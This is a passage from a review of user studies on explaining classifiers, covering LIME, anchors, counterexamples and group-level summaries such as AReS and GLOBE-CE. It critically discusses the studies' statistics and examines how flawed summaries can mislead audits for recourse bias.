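The participants were 32 undergraduates with some training in computer science or statistics. In one version of the test, they studied 16 of the classifier's predictions without explanations and then predicted its output for new inputs. They then studied the same 16 predictions with explanations and predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again. In the other version, they saw an input and its label and predicted the classifier's output for an altered copy, first without an explanation of the original prediction and then with one.

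The table shows how many percentage points people's accuracy rose or fell once they had explanations, with 95% margins of error. Without explanations, they were right about 71% of the time on the income data and 63% on film reviews.

| Explanation | Income data | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +11.3 (±8.8) | +1.0 (±9.6) |
| Anchor | +5.0 (±8.6) | +1.7 (±9.4) |
| Step-by-step path to a counterexample | +5.3 (±10.1) | −1.9 (±13.3) |
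| Most similar known example | +1.7 (±10.1) | +3.7 (±9.7) |
| All four together | +0.3 (±10.3) | +3.8 (±11.1) |

Only LIME on the income data clearly improved people's predictions. When Hase and Bansal grouped the results by version of the test instead, showing people the most similar known example helped them predict the classifier's output on altered inputs (+9.5 points), and nothing else had a clear effect. Two of the 20 overlapping comparisons were therefore significant, and chance alone would produce about one.

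The margins of error are too wide to show that anchors don't work. On the income data, the result is compatible with anything from a 3-point drop in accuracy to a 13-point gain. The test also forced people to answer, which removed the main advantage of anchors, that readers know when an anchor doesn't apply. Anchors may help people recognise which cases they can predict but not help them predict the rest.

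Neither experiment tested the kind of summary that greedy selection produces. In the 2020 study, participants had to remember 16 separate explanations not chosen for broad coverage, and some said this was hard. Hase and Bansal acknowledge that both LIME and anchors might do better with a well-chosen set.

One of their examples shows why a single anchor gives little information about what flips a prediction. A classifier labelled a review positive, and the anchor was the word "bittersweet". When the review was altered by replacing "bittersweet" with "teary" and making other changes, the classifier labelled it negative. The anchor doesn't apply to the altered review, so it gives the reader no reason to expect either label. After seeing explanations of various kinds, people predicted this label correctly in only 7 of 13 attempts.

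Participants rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed the classifier's reasons, but higher ratings did not reliably go with more accurate predictions of its behaviour.

### Giving similar people the same counterexample

Warren, Keane and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Groups of Instances Counterfactually for XAI*, tested whether shared counterexamples help people see a pattern. The idea came from dairy farmers, who wanted one explanation for several similar cows that a model predicted would fall ill.

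The experiment used the income data and 207 participants recruited online. One group saw a separate counterexample for each case, such as that Tom would have earned over $50,000 if he had worked 50 hours a week, Mary if she had worked 62, and Joe if he had worked 45. A second group saw the same target for similar people, such as 50 hours for all three. A third group saw the shared targets and a hint that the person belonged to a group with similar characteristics. These examples change only working hours, but the actual explanations changed two features, such as working hours and education.

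Participants first predicted 40 cases, made up of eight sets of five similar people. After each prediction, they saw the classifier's answer and a counterexample. They then predicted 40 new cases without feedback or explanations. These are the averages from the second phase and the questionnaires that followed:

| Measure | Separate counterexamples | Shared | Shared, with hint |
|---|---|---|---|
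| Correct predictions | 81.6% | 83.9% | 83.2% |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.96 | 3.94 | 4.05 |
| Satisfaction (eight questions, summed) | 26.6 | 25.8 | 28.5 |
| Trust (eight questions, summed) | 24.3 | 24.8 | 25.9 |

None of the overall differences between the three groups was statistically significant. The largest gap in accuracy was 2.3 percentage points, or about one question in 40.

Warren and colleagues nevertheless describe the benefits as "modest but definite", because they found significant upward trends on all four measures from separate to shared counterexamples and then to shared ones with a hint. The trend tests are weak support for this because the sample seems to have been the questions (40 for accuracy and eight for satisfaction), so the tests don't establish that the result would hold for other people. Average accuracy was also slightly lower with the hint than without it.

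Accuracy across all three groups rose from 79.5% in the first phase to 82.9% in the second, but every group saw counterexamples, so the rise could have come entirely from practice and feedback. The researchers also used only cases that the classifier got right, so people could predict many of its answers from general knowledge about incomes. Starting at about 80% left them little room to improve.

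The order of the cases may matter. Accuracy in the first phase tended to be higher for sets whose five members appeared close together, especially with the hint, where the correlation between spacing and accuracy was −0.69. With only eight sets, even that correlation falls just short of the usual threshold for significance. Warren and colleagues suggest showing similar cases one after another, but this still needs a direct test.

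### Deciding with a model's help

Many recent studies ask people to make decisions with a model's help rather than predict its output. As *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) points out, participants in such studies see both the model's output and the explanation, and researchers measure how much people rely on the output or how well the person and model perform together. A prediction test has to hide the output, because otherwise people could read off the answer.

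*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026) measured both. Its 236 participants worked with a model that estimates house prices, so its output is a number rather than a label. One group saw no explanations, and another saw how much each feature contributed to the price. A third saw a counterexample with exact values that would lower the model's estimate by €50,000. The fourth saw a range for each feature instead of exact values, much like the target regions in T-CREx.

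The experiment had three parts:

1. People saw a house, the model's estimate and any explanation, and guessed the true price. Those who saw ranges made smaller errors than those with no explanation.
2. People saw only the house and guessed both the true price and the model's estimate. No kind of explanation made a significant difference to either guess.
3. People chose whether to let the model estimate the price or do it themselves. Those who saw ranges chose the model more often than those with no explanation, but not when the researchers hid three of the house's ten features.

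Ranges therefore seem to have helped people use the model's estimate, without making them better at predicting it. Only ranges clearly beat having no explanation, but the kinds of explanation didn't differ significantly from one another, so the results don't support Röber and colleagues' claim that ranges are superior to the others. The researchers also kept the model's accuracy constant, so the experiment can't show whether people would rely on the model less when it was less accurate.

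In a larger study of loan decisions, *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) divided 288 people into six groups. One group had no help from a model, and another saw a model's prediction, its confidence and its overall accuracy. Each of the other four also saw one type of explanation: an anchor, three counterexamples, three similar applicants or a score for each feature. After eight practice cases, everyone accepted or rejected eight loan requests.

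No kind of explanation significantly improved accuracy at the strict threshold the researchers had set in advance (p < 0.01). Counterexamples came closest, with p = 0.015. A later analysis suggested that counterexamples led people to follow the model more often when it was right, but the analysis was unplanned and therefore less reliable. Participants also rated counterexamples as harder to understand than feature scores.

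Twelve people called the anchors useful and easy to understand, while twelve complained that they were hard to understand or gave no reasoning. An anchor is a rule for when the model gives a label, and it doesn't explain why that rule exists.

These decision studies can't settle whether people understand a model. Someone may predict a model's outputs perfectly and still make bad loans because the model is bad, or make good loans by following an accurate model they don't understand.

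### Finding a planted bias

A common auditing task is to check whether rejected people in one group would have to change more than those in another to be accepted, a disparity researchers call recourse bias. An auditor doesn't need to predict every label to do this.

Rawal and Lakkaraju tested AReS on this task in 2020 with 21 people. For the classifier, they wrote a set of bail rules with a deliberate racial bias. White defendants could change the outcome by changing one feature, such as getting a job, while everyone else had to change two, such as getting a job and owning property.

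About half of the participants saw an AReS summary divided by race. The rest saw averages of the changes that another method had found for individuals. Participants answered whether the classifier was biased against a racial group (yes, no or "hard to determine") and described any bias they found. Two evaluators marked the descriptions, and the researchers excluded one response on which the evaluators disagreed.

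Rawal and Lakkaraju repeated the study with 36 new people, using a neural network and a logistic regression that they had adjusted by trial and error until each was racially biased.

| Classifier | Detected a bias, AReS | Detected a bias, averages | Described it correctly, AReS | Described it correctly, averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten rules | 90% | 20% | 70% | 0% |
| Neural network | 88.9% | 44.4% | 55.6% | 11.1% |
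| Logistic regression | 88.9% | 88.9% | 66.7% | 44.4% |

The gap for the handwritten rules is unlikely to be due to chance. With ten people in each group, a gap as large as nine against two would occur less than 1% of the time if the explanations had no effect. The follow-up percentages fit groups of nine, so the neural network result is eight people against four. A gap that large would occur by chance about 13% of the time.

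The classifier's handwritten rules were also unusually easy for AReS to summarise because they had the same form as an AReS summary. AReS recovered them exactly, so participants were in effect reading the classifier itself. Real classifiers can rarely be recovered exactly, as the uneven success of AReS on them shows.

The averages, however, were a weak baseline. As *GLOBE-CE* points out, an average of individual changes can be wrong for the whole group. The averages did as well as AReS at revealing a bias in the logistic regression, perhaps because the individual changes came from linear approximations, which suit a linear model. The study therefore gives good evidence that a correct summary beats a misleading one, but weaker evidence about how AReS would compare with a sound alternative, such as each group's average cost.

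All three classifiers were biased, so a participant who called every classifier biased would have scored 100% on detection. The study therefore can't show how often an AReS summary would lead people to call a fair classifier biased. Participants' descriptions of the bias are a better measure because they are harder to guess correctly. The researchers had also divided the summary by race in advance, whereas a real auditor may not know which groups to compare.

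### The same rules with and without headcounts

The user study in *GLOBE-CE* shows that a high detection rate can be misleading. The researchers recruited 24 people with a background in AI and gave half of them explanations from AReS and half explanations from GLOBE-CE. Seven people failed a question checking that they understood the concepts. The researchers excluded them, evened up the groups, and analysed eight people per method. So many failures among people with relevant training suggest that recourse bias is itself a difficult idea.

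The first classifier was a decision tree with these rules for rejected applicants:

| Group | What they lack | Changes needed | Share of the group's rejected applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | job and property | 2 | 90% |
| Men | healthcare | 1 | 10% |
| Women | job, property and savings | 3 | 10% |
| Women | healthcare | 1 | 90% |

The rules look worse for women, because the longest one requires three changes and the equivalent rule for men requires two. But most rejected women need only healthcare. If each change costs 1, the average cost for men is

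0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.9

and the average cost for women is

0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2

By this measure, the recourse bias is against men.

Both groups saw the same rules, but only the GLOBE-CE version included the cost of each rule and the share of people it applied to. Seven of the eight people in each group reported a recourse bias. All seven in the GLOBE-CE group described it correctly, while none of the seven in the AReS group did. The AReS group could count the changes in each rule but could not tell how many people needed them.

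This result is evidence about what a summary should display, not about which algorithm finds better rules, because anyone could add the same two figures to an AReS summary.

How participants' answers are marked also depends on what counts as bias. The tree's requirements are stricter for a woman who has no job, property or savings than for a man in the same position, so a participant who noticed this had found a real difference. *GLOBE-CE* classes it as a bias in the model, separate from the average burden on rejected people. An auditor should look at both, because either one alone could make the classifier seem biased only against men or only against women.

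The researchers used the second classifier, a linear model of credit risk, to test the algorithms themselves. They made changes more costly for an invented group of foreign workers. They chose a linear model so that they could calculate the true minimum costs and compare each method's results with them. GLOBE-CE came close to these minimums, and AReS did not.

| Classifier | Reported a bias, AReS | Described it correctly, AReS | Reported a bias, GLOBE-CE | Described it correctly, GLOBE-CE |
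|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 7 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Linear model | 1 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 4 of 8 |

For the linear model, even the difference between four correct descriptions and none could plausibly be chance, since a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time. The decision tree's difference, seven correct descriptions against none, is too large to plausibly be chance.

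AReS users did very well in the study by its inventors and very badly in the study by the inventors of a rival method. Each team chose the classifiers, the display and the settings for both methods. Even if those choices were fair, the scores reflect the set-up as much as AReS itself. An independent team would have to test both methods on the same classifiers, including some without a bias.

### How gaps and excess costs mislead an audit

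An auditor who compares groups needs to know the smallest change that would alter the classifier's decision for each person. A summary can misstate this by recommending larger changes than necessary or by leaving out people for whom it found no change. *GLOBE-CE* explains that either fault can suggest a bias that isn't there or hide a real one.

Suppose that a bank's rejected applicants belong to group A or group B and need only a higher income. The table compares the average raise they really need with the average that a summary reports:

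| Fault in the summary | True average, A | True average, B | Reported, A | Reported, B | What the auditor concludes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| recommends too large a raise to B | £10,000 | £10,000 | £10,000 | £15,000 | a bias against B that doesn't exist |
| recommends too large a raise to A | £5,000 | £15,000 | £15,000 | £15,000 | no bias, although B needs three times as much |
| leaves out B's hardest cases | £10,000 | £10,000 | £10,000 | £2,000 | a bias against A that doesn't exist |
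| leaves out B's hardest cases | £2,000 | £10,000 | £2,000 | £2,000 | no bias, although B needs five times as much |

In the last two rows, half of group B needs £2,000 and the other half needs £18,000. The summary covers only the first half, so the average leaves out the people who are worst off.

Many of the methods compared earlier report average costs only for people whose prediction flipped, so an auditor who uses those averages should check coverage in each group. If a summary works for 95% of group A and 50% of group B, the average costs are not comparable. The lower coverage may itself be a sign of bias, or the method may just have searched badly for group B.

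Rawal and Lakkaraju warn that errors in an AReS summary could mask a bias or suggest one that doesn't exist, particularly for groups with few people in the data. They recommend investigating any apparent bias before acting on it.

An auditor can also measure how much each group has to change without a summary, by searching for the smallest change each person needs and averaging the results by group. *GLOBE-CE* suggests using individual searches like these as a benchmark for its own method. If the changes in a summary are much larger than those the searches find, the summary is recommending more than people need. The averages can reveal that one group has to change more, but to find out which changes account for the difference, the auditor still needs a summary or has to read many individual results.

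Even exact minimum costs depend on how the auditor measures difficulty. In the decision-tree example, getting a job and getting healthcare each have a cost of 1. If getting a job is much harder, the burden on men is even greater than the averages suggest.

People don't always prefer the nearest counterexample. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) reports a pilot study in which 20 people's choices matched the nearest counterexamples only 64% of the time. After a two-day study with 41 people in realistic credit scenarios, the researchers built a model of how individuals choose, and it predicted their preferences with 84% accuracy. An audit that measures only distance could therefore show two groups as equally treated even when one faces changes that its members consider much harder.
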